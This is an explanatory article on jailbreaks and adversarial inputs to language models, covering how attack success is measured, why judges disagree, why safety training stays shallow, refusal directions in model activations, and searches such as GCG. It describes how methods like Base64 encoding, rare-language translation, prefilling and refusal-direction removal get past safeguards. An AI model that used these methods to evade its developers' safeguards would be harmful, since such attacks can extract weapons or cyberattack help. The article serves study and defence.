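# Adversarial inputs that make language models produce harmful or biased output, and how they are detected

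## What these attacks are and how their success is measured

Adversarial inputs to a language model are prompts, documents or images that someone has worded, searched for or hidden to make the model produce output its developer trained it to withhold. The output may be help with a weapon or a cyberattack, abuse of a person, or worse treatment of one social group than of another. The best-known form is the jailbreak, an input with which a user gets past a model's safeguards. Developers use detectors to flag inputs, replies or patterns of use that look like an attack. Attackers and defenders both report results as percentages, but the same attack on the same model can score close to 100% or close to zero depending on who counts the successes and how.

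### The model and the safeguards around it

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete, so the probability of a whole reply is a product of many small steps. Writing for MLCommons, a nonprofit association that builds AI benchmarks, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, give the probability of a reply $y$ of $m$ tokens to a prompt $x_{1:n}$ as

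$$p(y \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Every factor depends on the prompt, so changing the prompt shifts the probability of every possible reply. An attacker looks for a prompt that makes a harmful reply likely.

How the system picks each token also affects whether an attack succeeds. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same reply every time. Most products instead sample tokens at random, and a temperature setting controls how often they pick less probable ones, so a model can refuse a request and then answer the identical request a moment later.

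After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text it is given. Developers therefore train it further, on examples and on ratings of its replies, until it is very likely to refuse requests in prohibited categories. In the deployed product, a system prompt, which the developer or an operator places ahead of the user's text, sets out how the model should behave. Guard classifiers, which are detectors trained on labelled examples, screen requests and replies, and monitoring systems track accounts over time. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes defences that alter the model's own behaviour from system-level defences, such as filters, that leave the model unchanged. Testing a model without its system-level defences can overstate what an attacker would get from the finished product, where a filter may block a reply that the model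 would produce.

### What counts as an input attack

An input attack changes only what the model reads while it is in use. Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants material in the training data. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model further on harmful examples, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training. Goel and colleagues classify harmful fine-tuning as a type of jailbreak, but separating it from input attacks is useful for detection. If someone has already trained a model not to refuse, an attacker can ask a plain question, and a detector that reads prompts may find nothing odd in it.

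Models also often answer harmful requests that nobody has disguised. When Goel and colleagues sent plain hazardous prompts to 39 models with public weights, about one in five replies broke the rules of the test. An attack's success should therefore be measured by how much it raises this baseline rate.

Some of these apparent failures are faults in the test. When many of the test prompts are not clearly harmful, a high success rate mostly reflects the choice of prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 supposedly forbidden prompts from a large published comparison of jailbreaks. Models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts without any attack. One of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly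 violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get something the developer has ruled out. If anyone is hurt, it is usually a third party. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user or developer places instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a page with hidden text containing instructions to send the user's files elsewhere, which makes the user the victim.

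The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" are not used consistently. Goel and colleagues quote a draft of an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, that treats prompt injection as the general mechanism and jailbreaking as the case where the user supplies the instruction. A narrower definition of prompt injection, in which the attacker is a third party, preserves a practical distinction. A provider can close the account of a user who jailbreaks its model, but in a prompt injection the account belongs to the victim.

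### Access, budget and goal

Saying that a model "can be jailbroken" means little without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. For input attacks, the threat model has to cover the attacker's access, budget and goal.

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's replies. Some services also reveal the probabilities of individual tokens, which an attacker can use to guide a search for a successful input. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an attack on an open model and then tries it on a closed one, so keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it from white-box methods.

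An attacker's budget includes tries, computing power, money, time and skill. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI (2026) used budget itself as a measure, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, and $24 was enough in the area where Grok was weakest. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one method that works across a wide range of prohibited requests) below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower bound that depends on how hard the testers tried. Cost estimates still add information to a percentage because they rise when an attacker has to work harder, even if the attack eventually succeeds.

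An attacker may want a single answer or a universal jailbreak that can be reused. A narrow jailbreak is enough for getting one fact, but not for getting help through a long project. Chouldechova and colleagues formalise all of this in three parts: a success criterion $s$, which determines whether a reply is the undesirable behaviour; a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the requests that matter; and conditions $\mathcal{C}$ covering access and resources. Researchers cannot test against $s$ and $\mathcal{D}$ directly, so they use an imperfect judge $J$ in place of $s$ and a finite list of requests in place of $\mathcal{D}$. These two substitutions cause much of the confusion in published results.

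### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted requests for which an attack obtains the prohibited output. The definition sounds simple, but it needs a stated judge and a stated number of tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for $n$ requests with up to $K$ tries each as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

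where $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's reply to it on try $t$, and $J$ returns 1 for success. The formula counts requests, not replies. Suppose a tester sends 50 requests 100 times each and gets one successful reply for each of 20 requests. The ASR is 40%, although only 20 replies in 5,000 succeeded. Other papers report one try per request under the same name.

HarmBench was an early attempt to make these evaluations comparable. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with little overlap in the methods compared. They assembled 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defences under one procedure. They also found that the length of the reply could change the measured ASR by up to 30% when the judge looked for particular phrases. No earlier paper had standardised the length,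 and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

### How the judge changes the figure

The simplest way to measure success is to check the model's reply against a list of refusal phrases. The attack counts as a success if the reply contains none of them, even if the reply is useless.

Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on the scoring method. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the replies back. Its success rate was 96.0% (144 of 150 cases) by phrase matching, 62.7% by a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, and 2.7% (4 cases) by a model following a detailed scoring rubric. The attack ranked first of the eight by phrase matching and last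 by the rubric. When the researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, apparently because the model had treated translation as the task.

The rubric came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who had run into the same problem. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built StrongREJECT in response, with 313 forbidden prompts that have checkable answers and a judge that scores how useful a reply would be to the person asking. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling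 both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores zero, as does a rambling non-answer with the lowest rating for both specificity and convincingness. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores $(0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5$.

To check the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies and treated the median rating as correct. The table gives their results for five judges on a scale from 0 to 1. Bias is the average amount by which a judge overrates an attack, and error is the average distance from the human score in either direction.

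| Judge | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 prompted to rate harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 |

The moderation classifier underestimates how often attacks succeed because it is designed to detect offensive content, and a harmful answer can be polite. The HarmBench classifier is a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained specifically to identify whether a reply is an instance of a given harmful behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues also proposed a preliminary test of whether such classifiers can handle replies that refuse first and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and replies that contain a different harm from the one requested. Many of the classifiers then in use did badly on it.

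Souly and colleagues were evaluating their own method, so independent tests are stronger evidence. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. On the larger set, the StrongREJECT rubric matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES, a newer judge, splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It matched 92.3% of the labels but counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. JADES and the larger set have the same authors, which may have given JADES an advantage, but it also did best on the other set.

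The weaker judges performed poorly on the other set, which contains no outright refusals. One of them, which prompts a model for a single overall verdict, had a precision of 64.7%, meaning that more than a third of the attacks it labeled successful had failed.

Many replies to jailbreaks are neither refusals nor useful answers. Souly and colleagues suspected that this happens because jailbreaks make a model less competent as well as less likely to refuse. They tested this on Dolphin, a model trained never to refuse, so that only its competence could vary between jailbreaks. The jailbreaks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores when applied to harmless multiple-choice questions.

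Jailbreaks can still be effective as a class, even though most of the 37 methods in the study scored poorly. An attacker who could pick the best method for each request would have averaged 0.95 or more on all three safety-trained models tested, which dated from 2024 or earlier.

Judges with decent overall accuracy can still mislead when they err differently on different models. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate on single tries, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

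$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that it recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models, both of which an attack truly beats half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. Because the mistakes fall differently, the judge reports 60% for one model and 46% for the other. A reader would conclude that the second model is safer, and there would be nothing to it.

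### Trying again

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 98% chance in 392 tries.

In a 2023 paper that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, Huang and colleagues reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string to append to the request. Their method drew 392 replies per request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG drew only one reply. The two percentages therefore measure different things and don't show which attack is better.

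Repeating a forbidden request unchanged is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified forbidden requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best one scored 88% on the same model, under a similar but not identical judge. Nguyen and colleagues tried each unmodified request 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the preference-trained classifier, 50% by the StrongREJECT-style judge and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. Even at the lowest of these rates, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

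Changing the number of tries can also change which attack has the higher success rate. In the same study, an attack that rewrites the request over several rounds had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that nests the request in layers of fiction. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave the fiction attack five replies instead of one, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%.

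Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of useless replies as successes has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success over 100 independent useless replies to the same request.

Independence, though, is only an approximation, and it can fail in either direction. One reason is that some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries only 43% of the requests will have succeeded, not the 63% expected if every request had a 1% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of spread in practice. Across 49 decoding settings, the one-try success rate on Llama 2 stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries climbed steadily with temperature,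 because more requests moved from practically no chance to a small one. *Escaping Alignment*, a 2026 paper on repeated sampling, makes the general point that when requests have different success rates, their average success rate grows more slowly with repeated tries than the simple formula implies, and the growth is close to a power law.

A best-of-many figure is also meaningful only if the attempts genuinely differ, a condition set out in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026). Under greedy decoding, the hundredth copy of a prompt gets the same reply as the first. Human attackers learn from failure, so their later attempts may be better than their earlier ones. A provider that monitors its accounts may also cut an attacker off long before the hundredth attempt.

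### MLCommons and the Resilience Gap

MLCommons has tried to turn all this into a standard measure. Goel and colleagues take 1,200 hazardous prompts across twelve categories and record how often a model's replies stay within the rules. They then rewrite each prompt with a battery of publicly known jailbreak techniques, send the results to the same model, and score the replies with the same judge. The Resilience Gap is the difference:

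$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate on plain prompts} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

Under attack, the safe rate across the 39 models fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. No model did better under attack, and 35 dropped by at least one grade on the benchmark's five-step scale. The draft version used only single-turn prompts built from templates or encodings, with no automated search, and did not name the models.

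Subtracting a baseline addresses the criticism that many attacks get credit for requests the model would have answered anyway. But the drop in the safe rate can also be small because the model was already often unsafe before the attack. Sexual content showed the smallest drop of any category, 6.41 points, but it also started from the lowest safe rate, 59.28%, so it had less room to fall.

The benchmark also weights every technique equally, so weak techniques dilute the effect of strong ones on the score, whereas an attacker would soon drop the weak ones. Goel and colleagues say the score does not measure risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

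The judge is a bigger worry. In calibration on attack-style prompts, it missed 17.1% of the replies that broke the rules and wrongly flagged 29.7% of those that did not. At that false-alarm rate, a model that never broke the rules would appear to do so on 29.7% of prompts, yet the 39 models together appeared to do so on only 20.1% of plain prompts. The judge must therefore raise fewer false alarms on plain prompts than it did in calibration. If it raises more when the prompt contains a jailbreak, some of the 20-point gap comes from the judge's errors, and the published figures do not allow a clean correction. Goel and colleagues say the judge's accuracy is lower than they would accept in a finished version. MLCommons has since released one, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which still lists the resilience gap among its keywords.

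## Why safety-trained models can still be made to misbehave

Jailbreaks work partly because of how developers train models to refuse. Researchers have traced this weakness in both the words of the reply and the model's internal activity. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open-weight models, since outsiders cannot inspect the internals of closed ones. Researchers have also made a separate mathematical argument that some weakness is unavoidable.

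### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the two causes that later papers cite most often. One, which they called competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, suppose a developer has trained an assistant to add a caution to every answer about mushrooms, and a user demands a one-word answer to whether supermarket mushrooms need washing. The assistant cannot give the caution and keep to one word. A jailbreak of this type adds an innocent-looking instruction to a forbidden request, so that the model cannot refuse without breaking the instruction.

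The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a vast range of text, but its safety training covers much less. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot not to give away the endings of detective novels, using only English examples. The chatbot may still name the murderer to someone who asks in Welsh, because it learned Welsh in its original training but was never trained to withhold endings in that language.

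Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then leading models, using 32 requests that the models' developers considered harmful. To check for competing objectives, they compared attacks with near-copies that lacked the feature thought to make them work. An instruction that discouraged the usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4, and on none when the researchers reversed it. Asking GPT-4 for an agreeable opening worked on seven requests (22%) and asking for a neutral greeting worked on two (6%), a difference of only five requests. Neither opening worked on Claude.

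To test mismatched generalisation, they wrote the requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into plain characters. This worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of those to Claude. It worked on only 3% of requests to the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 91% of that model's replies were unclear, apparently because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 was capable enough to read Base64, but its safety training did not cover requests written in it.

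Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against them, but at least one of the other methods succeeded for each of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not by itself solve the problem, because the training goals conflict and new abilities keep adding inputs that safety training has to cover.

These results are now too old to be a guide to particular products. Wei and colleagues also counted any on-topic reply as a success without grading its quality, which probably made some attacks look more useful than they were. Because they could not see how the models had been trained, they describe their evidence as indirect. A deeper problem is that almost any successful attack can be assigned to one cause or the other afterwards. An odd formatting demand, for example, both conflicts with refusal and lies outside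 the safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for such failures "insufficiently understood".

A controlled experiment in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives more direct support for mismatched generalisation. The researchers trained OLMoE, an open model, to resist one type of attack, then tested it against three types using harmful requests absent from its training. Its safety score rose from 0.22 to 1.00 against the attack used in training, but changed little against the other two, from 0.25 to 0.30 and from 0.20 to 0.18. Training on either of the other attacks transferred somewhat better in some cases, and training on a mixture gave good protection against all three. At least in this model, protection therefore depends heavily on which attacks the training includes,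 and broader training can narrow the gaps.

Broader tests of newer models show a similar pattern. In *aiXamine* (2026), which evaluates models through their replies alone, the gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 47 points on jailbreak tests, compared with 16.8 on tests of ordinary safety alignment. The paper likens this to overfitting, where a system learns its training examples too closely, but stronger attacks in some categories may also have widened the gap. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines the hypothesis that a model can resist several attack methods individually but fail when they are combined, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when their best combination worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4.

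### Safety training that reaches only the first few words

The effect of an agreeable opening has a more specific explanation. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of everything after it:

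$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can make a harmful reply very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its first token. The probability of the rest of the reply, given that token, may stay as high as it was before training. In that case, anything that gets the model to produce the first token also gets it to produce the rest.

Qi and colleagues first showed that a model would look quite safe in an ordinary test if it had learned only to start its replies with a refusal. They gave 330 harmful requests to a base version of Llama-2-7B, which had received no safety training, and 68.6% of its replies were harmful. When they supplied the first few words of an apologetic refusal and let the model continue, only 2.1% were harmful. For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

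They then checked whether the safety-trained versions had taken the shortcut. At each position in a set of harmful replies, they compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful reply. People write example refusals that decline from the first words, so the examples don't show a model how to stop partway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover.

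To test whether deeper training would help, Qi and colleagues further trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 256 examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then changes to a refusal. They mixed in harmless instructions to keep the model useful. The table gives the attack success rate before and after this training. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, which some services allow.

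| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The experiment is good evidence that depth matters, but it probably overstates the protection. On average, half the safety examples were plain refusals with no harmful opening, so extra practice at refusing may account for part of the gain. The automated search also usually aims for an agreeable opening, which the new training made less useful. An attacker who knew about the training could aim for something else, and even the old search succeeded nearly one time in five.

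Shallow training remains a research problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, with a staged version of it. Across three models, the average suppression of unsafe tokens between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged method also resisted prefilling better. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to a model's tendency to continue a reply the way it began. If this is right, the problem extends beyond the opening, and attacks that act later in a reply may exploit the same tendency.

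A model may also still detect harm internally while it writes a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through such replies, and read the model's activations there. The later the tokens were inserted, the more clearly the activations separated harmful text from harmless text. Shallow training may therefore leave a model able to recognise harm in its own reply but not inclined to stop.

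### The refusal direction

For each token, a model's layers compute a long list of numbers, its activations. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions ($\mu$) and for harmless ones ($\nu$) and took the difference, $r = \mu - \nu$. They could then delete that direction from any activation $x$ by subtracting its component along $\hat{r}$, which is $r$ scaled to length one:

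$$x' = x - (\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" covers experiments on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer when the researchers removed a single direction from the models' internal activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

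Deleting the refusal direction requires access to the model's internals, so it is not an input attack, but Arditi and colleagues found a link between the two. In Qwen 1.8B, a small model, a suffix found by automated search reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests. Attention heads pull information from earlier tokens, and the heads that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix. This result comes from one suffix on one model, and they do not claim to have explained such attacks in general.

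Refusal may not depend entirely on one direction in a model's activations. When researchers permanently removed that direction from Llama-2 7B by editing its weights, the attack success rate was 79.9% without the default system prompt and 22.6% with it. The prompt contains safety guidelines, which apparently restored much of the model's refusal behavior through another mechanism.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied a wider range of refusals in three open models, including refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information and requests for things a model cannot do. They computed 11 directions and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly different. Adding any of them still raised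 refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Deleting the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the kinds of refusal unrelated to safety. A single direction can evidently control refusal even when the model uses several to represent it.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that cones of directions, each containing infinitely many, can control refusal. In small Qwen2.5 models, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no small part of the model that was responsible for refusal. Disabling any single attention head or an entire attention layer in the 1.5-billion-parameter version left refusal fully intact.

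Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) measured an internal signal for each. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still registered the request as harmful. Some prompts that use persuasion also changed the harmfulness signal, and the model registered the request as harmless. Attacks that look equally successful can therefore work in different ways, and a detector that reads activations might catch one and miss another. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found distinctive internal patterns for jailbreak prompts in several open models, but they caution that a layer showing these patterns does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

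### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In principle, this can help them detect a harmful request they initially missed. Whether a model refuses can therefore depend on its chain of thought as well as on its activations.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of a model's activations from that of its written reasoning. They used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained to imitate that larger reasoning model. When they altered the activations but kept the original reasoning, they reversed 39% of refusals. The same intervention reversed 70% when they removed the reasoning, so the reasoning had been helping to maintain the refusals. When the model wrote new reasoning under the altered activations, the figure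 rose to 94%. The new reasoning preserved 48% of that effect after the researchers stopped altering the activations, so written reasoning can also undo a refusal.

The single-direction account of refusal largely fails in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that deleting a direction measured at the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals, and deleting one measured at the end of the reasoning reversed none. Deleting a direction averaged over the whole chain of thought removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. However, *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that one direction still controls refusal in another reasoning model, Qwen3-14B.

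Researchers disagree about when a reasoning model decides whether to refuse a request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that the choice is already strongly encoded at the start of the reasoning, and that later thinking often has little influence on it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in several poorly aligned models, signs of refusal stay strong through most of the reasoning and drop sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes models that first recognise a request as harmful, then reverse that judgment partway through their reasoning.

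Differences between models and between ways of reading the activations may explain some of this. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also did not study jailbreaks directly, and an attack might change the timing. It is too early to assume that longer reasoning makes a model either harder or easier to jailbreak. Models that share a type of weakness are also not equally easy to exploit, as the wide spread in FAR.AI's cost estimates shows.

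### The argument that some prompt will always work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a proof that training cannot make a model safe against all prompts if it only makes bad behaviour rare. People often summarise the result as saying that some prompt can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability. The theorem needs more than that. Its premises are:

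1. Every sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would produce.
2. The model's distribution over text, $P$, is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one, and the weight $\alpha$ of the bad component is above zero: $P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha)P_{+}$.
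3. The bad component stays bad. Whatever the prompt, its average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$.
4. The two components stay distinguishable. However much text has already come from the bad component, each further sentence favours it over the good one by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

The proof works by changing the balance between the components. After the model reads a prompt $s$, the odds that it will continue in the manner of the bad component are

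$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

By premise 4, a prompt made of sentences typical of the bad component multiplies these odds by a factor of about $e^{\beta}$ or more per sentence. Growth like that eventually overcomes any starting weight, however small. For any margin $\epsilon$ above zero, there is a prompt that brings the average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

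$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of $e^{-20}$, about one in 485 million, and $\beta$ is 5. Both values are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences.

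The proof's conclusion follows if its premises hold, but they may not describe real models. Premise 2 is easy to satisfy by itself, since any distribution can be split into a mixture in many ways. Premises 3 and 4 are more restrictive. For example, a model could produce a rude sentence one time in a billion, at random, whatever it has just read. No prompt would make rudeness more likely, even though its probability is not zero. The theorem does not apply to this model because the model has no component with a fixed weight that stays rude sentence after sentence. A real model is more vulnerable than this because it adapts to its context, and it may well have learned from text whose authors were consistently rude.

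Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used that as a stand-in. When they fed the copy's text to the original model, the original's average score turned negative after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. Adding a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. The experiment shows that a safety-trained model can be drawn into imitating bad text, but it does not establish that the model is the kind of mixture the theory requires, since a general tendency to imitate context could produce a similar result. The tested behaviours were also attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a sentence that scores badly on these is much easier to produce than correct help with a long technical task.

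The theorem also limits only the length of a successful prompt, not the time, money or number of attempts needed to find one. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker has no access to the bad component from which the proof draws its sentences. Their experiment suggests that an attacker can instead use a copy of the model trained to behave badly, which is easiest to make when the model's weights are public.

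The result also doesn't automatically carry over to a product with external filters. Wolf and colleagues do cover one control on outputs, in which a system samples $n$ replies and returns the best-behaved one. They show that this lengthens the required prompt by only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. But that system always returns a reply, while a filter can block every one. If a filter stopped 99% of harmful replies whatever the prompt, harmful output would still be possible, but no prompt could raise its probability above 1% on a single try. Real filters work better on some prompts than on others, and attackers can look for the prompts on which they fail.

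## Attacks found by automated search

A program can search for a successful prompt much as a person would, by changing the input and keeping the changes that help. Some programs use the model's weights to choose changes, while others use only its replies. The type of search affects how many prompts the attacker has to send and whether the final prompt looks strange.

### From universal triggers to GCG

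Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they are attached to. To find such a trigger $s$ for a target output $\tilde{y}$, they minimised the average loss over inputs $t$ from a dataset $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(s; t))\right]$$

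Here $f$ is the model, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model is unlikely to give the target output. Averaging over many inputs makes the trigger universal. Three words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another test, models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. A single added word made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. The effective words matched known biases in the training data, so the search had partly found shortcuts the models had already learned.

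Wallace and colleagues needed white-box access to run the search, but anyone could reuse the triggers it found. One trigger found on the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model, also made a version three times the size produce racist text.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied the idea to chat models that developers had trained to refuse. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, looks for a suffix $s$ to add to a request $x$ so that the model is likely to begin its reply with an agreeing opening $y$:

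$$\min_{s}\; -\log p(y \mid x + s)$$

The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin its response with $y$, about 0.69 when the chance is one in two, and about 13.8 when the chance is one in a million. To make one suffix work on many requests, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for all the requests. They could also add up losses from several models.

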